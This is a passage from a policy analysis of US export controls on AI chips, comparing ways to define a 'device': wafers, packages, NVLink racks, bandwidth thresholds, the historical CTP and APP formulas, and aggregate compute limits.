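Tesla gave the tile very fast links at its edges so that several tiles could work together. Their combined bandwidth is 60 times the October 2022 threshold, while the WSE-3's is half the threshold. A bandwidth limit would therefore restrict the tile, which is the less powerful of the two, and not the WSE-3. The difference comes from the links each company chose to put at the edge, not from cutting the wafer.

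TSMC has since announced SoW-X, a system-on-wafer design that can include HBM, which would count toward the January 2026 bandwidth ceiling. Sixteen dies with 4,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth each, the B200's rate per die, would total 64,000 GB/s, nearly ten times the ceiling. The WSE-3 has over 300 times as much memory bandwidth as that, but none of it counts toward the ceiling.

### Should cutting the wafer change the count?

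If Cerebras cut a WSE-3 into its 84 printed copies and rejoined them with links fast enough to keep performance the same, the total TPP would still be 250,000 and the density 5.4. The chip's legal treatment would also stay the same if BIS counted all the joined logic dies as one integrated circuit, which is the better reading of its rules.

If the manufacturer cut the wafer apart and paid to reconnect the dies, and BIS counted each die, the same machine would consist of 84 circuits, each with a TPP of about 3,000. At a density of 5.4, each circuit would drop from 3A090.a to the milder 3A090.b and be far below the ceiling of 21,000.

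A seller might argue that a wafer-size product is an electronic assembly and not one integrated circuit. A Dojo tile, for example, includes power and cooling parts that look separable. Cerebras describes the removable module in its newest hardware, the CS-4, as a "three-dimensional package". The module contains the wafer and its power conversion, cooling and input-output electronics. If BIS accepted the module as a package in the legal sense, the wafer would connect only to other circuits in its own package, so its interconnect bandwidth under the 2026 definition would be zero. For both products, the sensible test is whether the logic dies are permanently joined, regardless of what is attached around them.

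A better argument for some difference in treatment is that an uncut wafer leaves the factory as a nearly finished processor, while dies meant for a wafer-size assembly exist first as separate goods. A customer could buy the dies in one country and have them joined in another, as Huawei's 910C showed on a smaller scale. That justifies an extra check on loose dies, such as BIS's presumption for foundries, but not a lower count for the finished assembly, which gives its buyer the same computing power as an uncut wafer.

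## Racks that work as one machine

A scale-up domain joins finished packages with cables and switches that a technician can unplug, unlike the permanent wiring that joins the silicon in a wafer-scale processor. The packages still work closely enough to share a single layer of an AI model, and makers increasingly sell the whole group as the product. When NVIDIA announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 in July 2026, it presented the rack more as a cheaper way to produce AI output than as a faster chip, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026).

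### How the packages share work

Each Blackwell package in an NVL72 has 18 NVLink connections of 100 GB/s, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Data therefore passes through only one switch chip between any two packages, and a package can use its full 1,800 GB/s whichever packages it exchanges data with.

A program on one GPU can read or write another GPU's memory by using an address in that memory. The hardware carries the request and any returned data through a switch, without a CPU handling each transfer.

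A GPU still reads other GPUs' memory more slowly than its own. A Blackwell GPU reads its own HBM at 8,000 GB/s but receives at most 900 GB/s over NVLink, about a ninth as much. The gap is wider in the Vera Rubin rack, for which Wccftech gives a total bandwidth of 1.6 million GB/s for HBM and 260,000 GB/s for NVLink. Only half of the NVLink figure is incoming traffic, so each GPU reads its own memory about 12 times as fast as it reads the other GPUs' memory.

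The links are still fast enough for tensor parallelism across the whole rack, with each package holding 1/72 of every layer's parameters.

Suppose the rack processes 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and the model represents each token by 16,000 numbers of 16 bits. The results take up 32 MB, and each package has to send about 64 MB to combine them. That takes 0.07 milliseconds over NVLink and 0.64 milliseconds over the data-centre network. A model with 100 layers might need 200 such exchanges, which would take 14 milliseconds within the rack or 128 milliseconds between racks.

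### Machines from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 servers with four Rubin packages each, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). The article reported in September that the server maker Supermicro had begun shipping it.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) describes a machine that fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers in total, each with eight two-die Ascend packages, and the other four hold switches. Each server also has seven switch chips, each connected to 16 switch chips in the switch racks, so a server has as much bandwidth to the rest of the machine as it has internally. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and latency is less than a microsecond higher.

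Google's pods use its own AI processors, called TPUs. In the Ironwood generation, introduced in 2025, a pod has up to 9,216 packages. Each connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant TPU has to pass through others. Most of the links within a rack of 64 TPUs are copper. Between racks, data travels as light through switches that steer it with tiny movable mirrors, which lets Google regroup the racks into one large pod or many small ones.

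| Machine | Packages | Processing dies | GB/s per package, both directions | TPP of one package | TPP of all packages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | 1,800 | 40,000 | 2.9 million |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 144 | 3,600 | 140,000–200,000 | 10–14 million |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 768 | 784 | 12,032 | 4.6 million |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 18,432 | 1,200 | 36,912 | 340 million |

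The range for Vera Rubin reflects the two speeds NVIDIA advertises for 4-bit numbers, 3.6 million trillion operations per second for running trained models and about 2.5 million trillion for training. The higher speed may depend on compressing the data, in which case BIS's rule about dense calculations would probably exclude it.

Huawei's test results support the Ascend figure. Zuo and colleagues report that a package processed 6,688 input tokens per second, or 4.45 for each trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing 6,688 by 4.45 gives a peak of about 1,503 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 12,024.

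Each Huawei package has less than a third of the TPP of a GB200 package, but the whole machine has 1.6 times the TPP of the GB200 rack because it connects more packages.

### The rack that changed its name

In March 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. He reasoned that the NVL72 should have had 144 in its name because each package contains two GPU dies. NVIDIA would count dies from the next generation on and call the Rubin rack NVL144. Huang apologised on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap*.

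The research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the NVL144 would have the same type of rack and the same number of packages, 72, as the Blackwell version. It predicted that the name would be "a constant point of clarification".

NVIDIA still used the new name at its Washington conference in October 2025, and HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* again explained that the number of packages was unchanged. By January 2026 the company was calling the rack NVL72. Counting dies was apparently too great a departure from the earlier names, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

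NVIDIA later reused the name NVL144 with a different meaning. In 2025 it had announced Kyber, a larger rack for the later Rubin Ultra chip. Kyber was to have 144 packages of four dies each, so it was named NVL576, after the number of dies. *Nvidia пришлось отложить проект самой мощной стойки ускорителей Rubin Ultra* (MPAK, 2026) explains that by July 2026 the Kyber rack was called NVL144, and the number now referred to packages.

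If a regulator had relied on the maker's count, a limit of 100 GPUs per scale-up domain would have ruled out the Rubin rack in October 2025 and allowed it in January 2026, although the hardware was the same. The same change in counting would have doubled the bandwidth "per GPU" from 1,800 to 3,600 GB/s.

### How US law treats a rack

A rack, like any other computer, falls under entry 4A090 if a single chip inside it reaches the limit in 3A090.a. For a Vera Rubin NVL72, any one of its 72 GPUs is enough. The October 2023 rule left paragraph b of 4A090 empty. BIS has since filled it, and its guidance now refers to paragraphs a and b, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

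The entry therefore treats a powerful machine made of weak chips more leniently than a weak machine with one powerful chip. A computer with a single A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, falls under 4A090. A rack of 72 chips that each have the TPP and density of NVIDIA's H20 does not, although their combined TPP is about 170,000, or 34 times that of the A100. (The government restricted the H20 itself later, by letter.)

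The January 2026 ceilings have the same weakness. If an American company made a machine identical to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, each of its packages would be well below the TPP ceiling of 21,000. The GB200's packages are above it, even though a rack of them has less combined computing power than the CloudMatrix 384.

A company or trade group that BIS did not name objected to 4A090 for a different reason. It argued that the entry creates a "see through" rule, under which officials look past the product to a single part inside it. The State Department's arms-export rules work in a similar way. The commenter considered this too broad for civilian products and asked BIS to exempt computers with a single 3A090 chip, unless someone had built in the chip to avoid a licence.

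BIS refused, replying that without the entry, sellers could get around 3A090 by putting controlled chips into larger products. It also said the entry was not a see-through rule, because the computer has its own classification and the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics. It added that exporters already had to determine the performance of a computer's CPU under an older entry.

The point about circumvention is persuasive, because installing a chip in a server takes little effort and does not make the chip less useful. The rest of the reply is weaker. The computer gets its own entry number, but only because of the chip inside. The comparison with the older entry is also imperfect, because that entry uses the CPU's speed to calculate the computer's performance, whereas one controlled chip is enough to bring a computer under 4A090. The objection is weak for an NVL72 anyway, because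 the GPUs are the main reason to buy the rack.

Morrison Foerster has also since called the November 2026 rule on remote access a "see-through" provision, because it covers American chips even after a company has built them into a foreign product. That rule does add up TPP, but for a data centre's service to certain customers rather than for a rack. Its threshold is 12 million, about the TPP of one Vera Rubin NVL72.

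In another answer, BIS said 4A090 does not cover routers or switches, the hardware that connects the packages into one machine. They are excluded even if they reach the entry's limits, because BIS classifies them as telecommunications equipment. Other entries may still apply. For example, 4A994, which has only anti-terrorism controls, covers equipment designed to connect computers externally at more than 0.08 GB/s, but exempts internal connections such as backplanes. An NVL72's NVLink cables and switches are internal if the rack counts as one computer, but if it counts as 18, they are external and thousands of times faster than the threshold.

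### Is the rack one device?

Shared memory is the best technical reason to count a rack as one device. A note in the export regulations, written for an older performance formula, contains a usable test. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location through hardware, "without the involvement of any software mechanism". Zuo and colleagues describe the CloudMatrix 384 as one large "logical node" with globally addressable memory, which suggests that it would pass. An NVL72 might pass too, although software first has to set up access between the GPUs.

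Google's pod would probably fail the test, because its TPUs exchange data through transfers that software schedules. The test would then count 72 GPUs as one device and 9,216 TPUs as 9,216 devices. Designers could also easily keep a machine from counting as one device by adding a software step to each transfer, slowing it only slightly.

How the machine appears to software is an even less reliable guide. Each of the 18 servers in an NVL72 runs its own operating system, and programs have to divide their work among 72 GPUs, yet HotHardware wrote that the entire rack "can be treated as a single GPU". NVIDIA's software presents the two dies in a Blackwell package as one GPU, while Google's presents the two in an Ironwood package as separate devices. Either company could change this with a software update.

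A regulator also could not separate racks from ordinary clusters by asking whether software can spread one layer of a model across the machine. DeepSeek ran its models on groups of 144 H800s, each group in 18 servers connected by a data-centre network, and spread the specialised sub-networks in each layer across the whole group. Each GPU produced about 1,850 tokens per second.

Huawei ran DeepSeek's R1 model on the CloudMatrix 384, with one sub-network on each of 320 dies, and got 1,943 tokens per second from each package. Relative to peak speed, that was about 40% better than DeepSeek's own servers (1.29 tokens per trillion operations against 0.93). The fast links and the software Huawei wrote for the machine probably both helped, but DeepSeek's servers did the same kind of work without such links.

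It is easier to check whether a rack is sold as a unit. ServerNews reported that Microsoft received a Vera Rubin NVL72 in August 2026 as a complete rack weighing about 1.8 tonnes. A customs officer could identify such a rack without knowing anything about its memory.

But a seller could defeat this test by shipping the servers separately, and customers usually rent time on Google's pods without buying any hardware. Makers also sell units larger than a rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD has 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs, and James calls it "one supercomputer" in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

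The best argument against treating the rack as one device is that its owner can take it apart. A technician can replace one server, and even the memory modules beside the CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack are removable. In the export regulations' terms, the rack is therefore more like an electronic assembly than an integrated circuit. A Cerebras wafer also keeps working when some of its cores fail, but nobody can remove a core from it.

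The parts of a scale-up domain are separable, so the owner can change which ones belong to it after the sale. Huawei's software forms "logical supernode instances" from whichever servers an operator chooses, and Google can regroup its racks with mirrors. Regrouping does not change the TPP of each package, but a limit on the domain would have to cover the largest group the owner could assemble, and an exporter may not know how large that is.

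As with dies in a package, calling the rack one device would tighten a compute limit and loosen a bandwidth limit. These are the figures for an NVL72 with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, leaving out the links to CPUs:

| Device | TPP | Bandwidth to the outside (GB/s) | GB/s per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One package | 60,000 | 2,000 | 33 |
| Whole rack | 4,320,000 | 14,400 | 3.3 |

A bandwidth limit on the whole rack would not cover NVLink, which accounts for nine-tenths of each package's outside bandwidth, so the package is clearly the better boundary for limiting bandwidth. A limit on a rack's total computing power would catch machines made of many weak chips, but it would work better as an additional limit on the computer than as a new definition of the chip.

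### Optical links and the size of a domain

Copper has kept scale-up domains small. An electrical signal weakens as it travels, and signals with higher data rates weaken sooner. At NVLink's speed, an ordinary copper cable works over only a couple of metres, so NVIDIA packs its 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled rack.

Enlarging the rack has proved difficult. According to a SemiAnalysis report, problems with a large circuit board have delayed NVIDIA's Kyber rack to 2028 (described in James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA had also cancelled a stopgap design after customers objected.

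Light in a glass fibre loses far less strength over distance than an electrical signal in a wire. Huawei already connects the racks of the CloudMatrix 384 with optical links, using separate modules that convert electrical signals to light. These modules add cost and use a lot of power.

Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the package, next to the silicon, so the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres or centimetres. NVIDIA announced network switches with co-packaged optics in March 2025, and several companies are developing similar links for processors.

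With such links, distance adds delay but hardly affects bandwidth. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through fibre, or 0.5 microseconds for 100 metres. In the earlier example, combining the results of one step took about 71 microseconds over NVLink. If the packages exchange data in two rounds, moving them 100 metres apart adds 1 microsecond, or 1.4%, and moving them one kilometre apart adds 10 microseconds, or 14%.

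So 72 packages in different parts of a building could work together almost as well as 72 in one rack. A rule that defined the device as a rack or cabinet would lose its purpose, because the owner could spread the packages out and keep most of the performance. A rule based on shared memory would still apply, but the "device" could be as large as a data hall.

Defining the device as a package holds up better, because the January 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth applies whether data leaves the package as light or as an electrical signal, and however far it then travels.

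But the optical converter is usually a separate die, so a seller could make the same argument as for the MI325X and claim that the processor's interconnect bandwidth is zero. BIS could prevent this by counting all traffic that leaves the package, whichever die it passes through.

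## Defining a device by how fast its parts are connected

Packages and racks change with every generation of hardware, so a regulator could instead define a device by how closely its processors work together. US export rules have done this for whole computers since 1991, using two successive formulas.

The Composite Theoretical Performance and Adjusted Peak Performance formulas come from US law, as do some older controls on links between computers. Recent definitions of a computing cluster come from a revoked executive order and two proposals. The speed threshold for chips, the graded discount and the ratio cap are hypothetical rules designed to test the idea on current hardware.

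### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, US rules rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The official technical note, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), starts from the computing element, typically one arithmetic unit. The exporter finds each element's speed R and adjusts it for the length of the numbers, WL, in bits:

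TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation gets full credit, a 32-bit operation two-thirds and a 16-bit operation half. The exporter then ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and combines them:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + … + Cn × TPn

The fastest element counts in full. Each of the others is multiplied by a coupling factor C, which depends on how it is connected. If the elements share memory, C is 0.75 for all of them. If they do not, C falls as the machine grows:

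| Element's place in the ranking | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| Above 256 | 0.30 × k |

The discount for link speed, k, is S/20, up to a maximum of 1. S is the total data rate of all the channels connected to the element, in megabytes per second (MB/s).

Take four processors of 40 MTOPS each that do not share memory:

With 10 MB/s each: 40 + 3 × 0.375 × 40 = 85 MTOPS

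With 20 MB/s or more each: 40 + 3 × 0.75 × 40 = 130 MTOPS

Halving the link speed cuts the rating by about a third, even though the processors are the same. Size has a larger effect. A thousand equal processors with fast links have the rating of about 353.

Packaging does not affect these results. The note says that one chip or one board may contain several computing elements, and the exporter counts them the same way wherever they are.

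CTP quickly became outdated as hardware got faster. A gigabit Ethernet port carries 125 MB/s in each direction, so even cheap links came to exceed the 20 MB/s at which the link discount ended. The rule also waived this discount for elements 2 to 12 if they were faster than 50 MTOPS, a speed that ordinary processors soon passed.

The government had to keep raising the limits as well. For one group of countries, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set a limit of 33,000 MTOPS in March. Seven months later the agency, now BIS, raised it to 45,000 in another rule with the same title. The main national security threshold was 260 MTOPS until 1998. By 2002 it was 190,000, according to *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

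### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2006, BIS had concluded that CTP ranked computers in the wrong order. It overrated clusters of cheap processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers and were more valuable for military research. One reason was that CTP counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

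It was also hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a maker's confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree about the answer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

Officials had considered alternatives since 1999, including a formula that took account of memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS reported that all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP. The United States and Japan instead proposed a simpler formula, which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, adopted in December 2005:

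APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the licensing threshold in 2006 was 0.75 WT.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a sum over processors, and a slower link does not reduce how much a processor counts. Two notes set out which processors to include. Exporters must add up processors that share memory and that the maker specially designed to work together. They must also add up separate groups of processors and memory if specially designed hardware connects them. They do not add processors connected by a local area network, by shared input-output links or by software.

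In practice, BIS looks at the type of network. The guide exempts industry standards such as Ethernet and InfiniBand but includes proprietary high-performance networks. Its examples show how much the type of network matters. Both machines in the table use AMD Opteron processors of the same speed, and the number of servers is chosen to give them equal totals.

| Machine | Network | Processors in the sum | APP (WT) |
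|---|---|---:|---:|
| 256 servers with 4 processors each | Ethernet | 4 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors | Proprietary | 1,024 | 1.597 |

The Cray's performance is more than twice the threshold. The Ethernet cluster would be far below it no matter how many servers it had, because BIS counts only the fastest server.

This approach draws a fairly clear boundary for today's hardware. The 72 packages in an NVL72 would probably count together, because they are connected by NVLink, a proprietary network that gives GPUs access to one another's memory. Racks connected to each other by InfiniBand would be counted separately. The number of dies in each package would not matter, since the guide tells exporters to add up all processors "independent of how they are packaged".

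A network's type is a poor guide to its speed. An open standard as fast as NVLink would be exempt under the same reasoning. APP is also a poor measure of AI hardware because it ignores numbers shorter than 64 bits. A chip that handles only 16-bit and shorter numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

APP is still in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the licence exception named after it, and as of August 2026 the Export Administration Regulations required exporters to state a computer's APP when applying for a licence.

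### Older controls on links

Entry 4A003.g of the 2006 control list also covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 GB/s. BIS later raised the threshold to 2 GB/s per link in one direction. A single NVLink connection on a Blackwell package carries 25 times that threshold.

The 0.08 GB/s limit in the weaker entry 4A994 was in place by 2006 and is still in force. Another part of 4A994 covered circuit boards that were designed to combine 16 or more processors or had more than 0.04 GB/s of bandwidth to other processors.

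These numbers are very small by current standards, but the exemptions are broad. Both entries for external links exclude internal connections, passive equipment such as plain cables, and the controllers that attach a computer to a network. Because internal connections are excluded, a maker can take a fast link out of these entries by moving it inside the computer.

### Clusters in recent law and proposals

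Governments returned to link speed when they tried to define large AI clusters. An executive order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require owners of such clusters to report them. A year later, BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that used a higher link speed in its definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses a much lower one.

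| Definition | Status | Link speed that joins machines | Size of cluster covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Revoked | Over 100 Gbit/s, within one data centre | 10^20 operations per second |
| BIS rule, 2024 | Proposed | Over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 dense operations per second |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Published proposal | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers | More than the equivalent of 16 H100 GPUs |

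The order was no longer in force by the end of January 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) printed instructions for reviewing everything agencies had done under it.

These definitions identify clusters rather than chips. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs at the GB200's 8-bit speed, or 278 racks of 72 GPUs each.

The order's wording also leaves it unclear whether to measure links separately or together. Cerebras' CS-3 has twelve 100 Gbit/s ports. None of them is "over" 100 Gbit/s, but together they carry 1,200 Gbit/s. The draft treaty avoids the problem by adding up all the bandwidth between servers.

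### A speed threshold for chips

A chip limit could use the same idea to define a device: *processing dies joined by more than X GB/s, both directions added, count as one device.* The table shows the results of this hypothetical rule with X set to 5,000, which is between the speeds of NVLink and the link inside a Blackwell package, and with X set to 500. The figure compared with X is each unit's total bandwidth to the others.

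| Hardware | Link (GB/s) | Devices at X = 5,000 | Devices at X = 500 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Two dies in one B200 | 10,000 | One, TPP 36,000–40,000 | One, TPP 36,000–40,000 |
| Eight B200s in a server | 1,800 | Eight, TPP 36,000 each | One, TPP 288,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1,800 | 72, TPP 40,000 each | One, TPP 2.9 million |
| Several Cerebras WSE-3 wafers | 300 | One per wafer, TPP about 250,000 | One per wafer, TPP about 250,000 |
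| Several WSE-3 Turbo wafers | 600 | One per wafer, TPP about 500,000 | One for the whole group |

A threshold of 5,000 gives nearly the same result as counting packages, but a threshold of 500 turns a limit on chips into a limit on servers and racks. A server with eight H200s would then count as one device and far exceed the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000, although each H200 qualifies by itself. A server with eight H20s would still qualify, at 18,944.

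On its own, the B200 is one device at either value of X. If X is 500, though, it becomes part of a larger device when the buyer plugs it into an NVLink server. An exporter who sells loose GPUs may not know whether the buyer will do this.

The results also change if X applies to each link separately. Each NVLink connection in an NVL72 carries only 100 GB/s, so the rack would be 72 devices even at the lower threshold. A regulator could prevent this by adding up each package's links, but that would make all 9,216 packages in one of Google's Ironwood pods a single device with a TPP of 340 million. Each of those TPU packages has 1,200 GB/s in total but only about 200 GB/s to each of its six neighbours.

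The number of devices on the wafer depends on what counts as the smallest part. The table treats an uncut die as indivisible. If the rule applied to the WSE-3's 900,000 cores instead, each with about 30 GB/s of bandwidth to its neighbours, the wafer would count as 900,000 separate devices at either threshold.

Suppose instead that the parts were the 84 printed copies of the pattern. If each copy is roughly square, about 104 cores line each edge, and neighbouring copies exchange between 800 and 1,500 GB/s, depending on how Cerebras counts directions. The wafer would be one device under a threshold of 500 GB/s, but 84 devices under a threshold of 5,000 GB/s, each with a TPP of only about 3,000. A rule based on link speed therefore needs a physical unit to start from, and the die is the most practical one.

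### How a chain of fast links can join a whole data centre

If A is joined to B and B to C, the rule counts all three as one device even if A and C have no direct link. The 2023 order deliberately took this approach by covering machines that were "transitively connected", so a path of fast links was enough. This suits a reporting rule meant to cover whole clusters, but it is a poor way to define a chip.

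If X is 100 GB/s, Blackwell's data-centre network, which provides 200 GB/s per GPU, is fast enough to merge every rack on a site into one device. A site with 40,000 GB200 GPUs would then count as one device with a TPP of 1.6 billion. Setting X at 500 GB/s avoids this for now, but the Rubin generation's network provides about 400 GB/s per GPU, so one more doubling would exceed that threshold too.

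The chain can extend beyond one building. KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, sells 400 and 800 Gbit/s lines between AI data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. The 2024 proposal did not require machines to be in the same data centre, so one 800 Gbit/s line might have merged two distant sites into one cluster, though an owner could have replied that the proposed text covered only "data center networking". With 20,000 GPUs at each site, the line would provide 0.01 GB/s per GPU, compared with 1,800 GB/s over NVLink.

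A better test would measure the group's weakest connection. The regulator would split the machine in two where the fewest links cross, then divide the bandwidth of those links by the number of packages on the smaller side. This applies the boundary model used earlier for links inside packages. The two distant sites would fail at 0.01 GB/s per package, while an NVL72 would pass.

Even this test depends on how the network is laid out. NVIDIA's DGX GH200 connects up to 256 GPUs through two levels of switches. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) gives 921.6 terabits per second between the GPUs and the lower switches, but only 460.8 between the lower and upper switches. If those figures cover one direction, each GPU has 900 GB/s to the lower switches and a 450 GB/s share of the bandwidth between the two levels, counting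 both directions.

If X is 500, 256 GPUs count as one device under a rule that measures connection speed at the GPU, but as 32 devices of eight GPUs each under a rule that measures it between the switch levels. Finding the weakest point is also difficult in a large irregular network, and the owner can move cables after an inspection. Most large AI machines have regular layouts, so an inspector could usually work from the network plan, but the chip's exporter would rarely have that plan.

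### The cliff just below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives designers an obvious speed to stay under. If X were 500 GB/s and NVIDIA cut the interconnect bandwidth of each package in an NVL72 from 1,800 to 499 GB/s, the TPP of the largest device would fall from 2.9 million to 40,000.

Slowing the rack's connections to 499 GB/s would reduce its performance much less than splitting it into separate machines. In the earlier example of a 100-layer model split across 72 packages, exchanging results takes 14 milliseconds over NVLink and 128 milliseconds over the data-centre network. At 499 GB/s it would take about 51 milliseconds. NVIDIA's A800 and H800 show that chipmakers will design chips to stay under such a limit.

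A regulator can reduce the gain by setting X low, but this makes chains more likely. The draft treaty instead treats chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner networks them "to perform workloads together". An owner therefore cannot avoid this definition just by slowing the links. But the last condition depends on how the owner uses the hardware, which a customs officer cannot determine by inspecting a shipment.

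Regulators also have to keep raising the threshold. BIS proposed tripling the order's link-speed threshold less than a year after it appeared. A schedule of automatic increases would avoid repeated rulemaking, but it would relax the rule as fast as the industry improved its links.

### A graded discount

A graded rule replaces the cliff with a slope, as CTP did. A simple hypothetical version for AI chips is:

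counted TPP = TPP of the fastest package + k × TPP of each other package

Here k is the package's bandwidth to the other packages divided by 2,000 GB/s, capped at 1. For 72 packages that each have a TPP of 40,000, the table compares this with the fixed threshold.

| Bandwidth per package (GB/s) | Largest device, threshold of 500 | Graded total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,800 | 2,880,000 | 2,596,000 |
| 501 | 2,880,000 | 751,000 |
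| 499 | 40,000 | 749,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 324,000 |

A designer who cuts the bandwidth from 501 to 499 GB/s now gains almost nothing.

But grading does not determine where the device ends. At 200 GB/s each, 40,000 packages have a graded total of 160 million, about 62 times that of the NVL72. Enough slow links will outweigh any fixed discount. CTP reduced this effect by lowering the coupling factor as a machine grew, but the total still had no upper limit.

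The coupling factors also affect comparisons between machines. With each package as one element and TPP as its speed, an NVL72 would count as 47 packages under CTP's factors, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 would count as 168. Huawei's lead in total computing power would shrink from 60% to 8%. The factors date from a time when machines were much smaller, and nothing suggests that they fit AI training.

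The most practical response to the missing boundary is to rate the product that the exporter ships. Entry 4A003.c already addressed sellers who ship the parts separately. Its 2006 version covered loose electronic assemblies designed to be combined, if the combination could exceed the APP limit for computers. It exempted assemblies made for a product family whose largest configuration stayed below that limit. A graded rule could similarly rate a GPU by the largest NVLink group that its maker supports, which would cover the GPU whether it was exported alone or in a rack.

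Measuring bandwidth is less of an obstacle than it was when officials rejected bandwidth formulas. NVIDIA publishes its NVLink speeds, and BIS's January 2026 policy already requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth. But the reference speed of 2,000 GB/s would become outdated, as CTP's 20 MB/s did. Rubin's NVLink runs at 3,600 GB/s, so a Rubin package would get no discount unless its maker cut the speed by more than 44%.

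### A cap on bandwidth relative to computing power

Another hypothetical rule would limit each package's outside bandwidth in proportion to its TPP, without searching for groups. The bandwidth figures here include links to other GPUs and the main link to the server or data-centre network, but not NVLink-C2C links to CPUs.

| Product | Outside bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | GB/s per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
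| NVIDIA H20 | 1,028 | 2,368 | 434 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 664 | 4,992 | 133 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,028 | 15,832 | 65 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 528 | 15,832 | 33 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 2,000 | 60,000 | 33 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 300 | about 250,000 | 1.2 |

Capping the ratio of bandwidth to performance removes the advantage of splitting a processor. Under a fixed cap of 600 GB/s per device, ten small chips could have a total of 6,000 GB/s. If the cap were instead 20 GB/s per 1,000 TPP, a chip with a TPP of 20,000 could have 400 GB/s. Ten chips with a TPP of 2,000 could have 40 GB/s each, which is the same total, and they would need some of it to communicate with one another.

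A designer can get around a ratio cap by adding computing power. An H20 with its present links would comply if NVIDIA raised its TPP from 2,368 to 51,400. Merging dies into one package has the same effect, and the WSE-3 would comply easily. A ratio cap therefore makes sense only alongside a cap on the package's TPP. With a TPP ceiling of 21,000, for example, a ratio of 20 would limit every package to 420 GB/s.

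A cap on the ratio of link speed to computing power would also become outdated. The ratio halved from the A100 to the H100 and again from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, because computing power rose faster than link speed. Blackwell Ultra at full speed has the same ratio as the deliberately slowed H800. A cap of 50 set in 2022 would have stopped the H100 but allowed Blackwell Ultra. Regulators would have to lower the cap over time, whereas they had to raise the CTP limits.

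The ratio is easier to check than the other two rules. Its inputs are usually on the datasheet, and the result for a package does not change when the buyer adds a switch or moves a cable. An exporter can calculate it before the sale without knowing how the buyer will connect the chip.

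## Counting total compute instead of chips

A regulator can also limit the total computing power that a country, a customer or a data centre gets, however many chips supply it. The usual measure is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. If a designer splits a processor in two, the number of chips doubles and the TPP of each one halves, so the sum stays the same:

200 B300s × 60,000 = 12,000,000

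400 B30As × 30,000 = 12,000,000

Counting total compute also makes it mostly irrelevant whether a chip is defined as a die or a package. A B200 adds 40,000 to the total whether it is counted as one package or as two dies of 20,000 each, and a Cerebras WSE-3 adds about 250,000 whether it is counted as one device or several.

Aggregate TPP does not depend on how the chips are connected. A thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million whether they share a fast network or are still in their boxes. This suits an export quota, because the buyer can add the network later. It is less suitable for identifying a machine that could train a large model, so a rule with that aim also needs a test for which chips to add together.

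### Allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule

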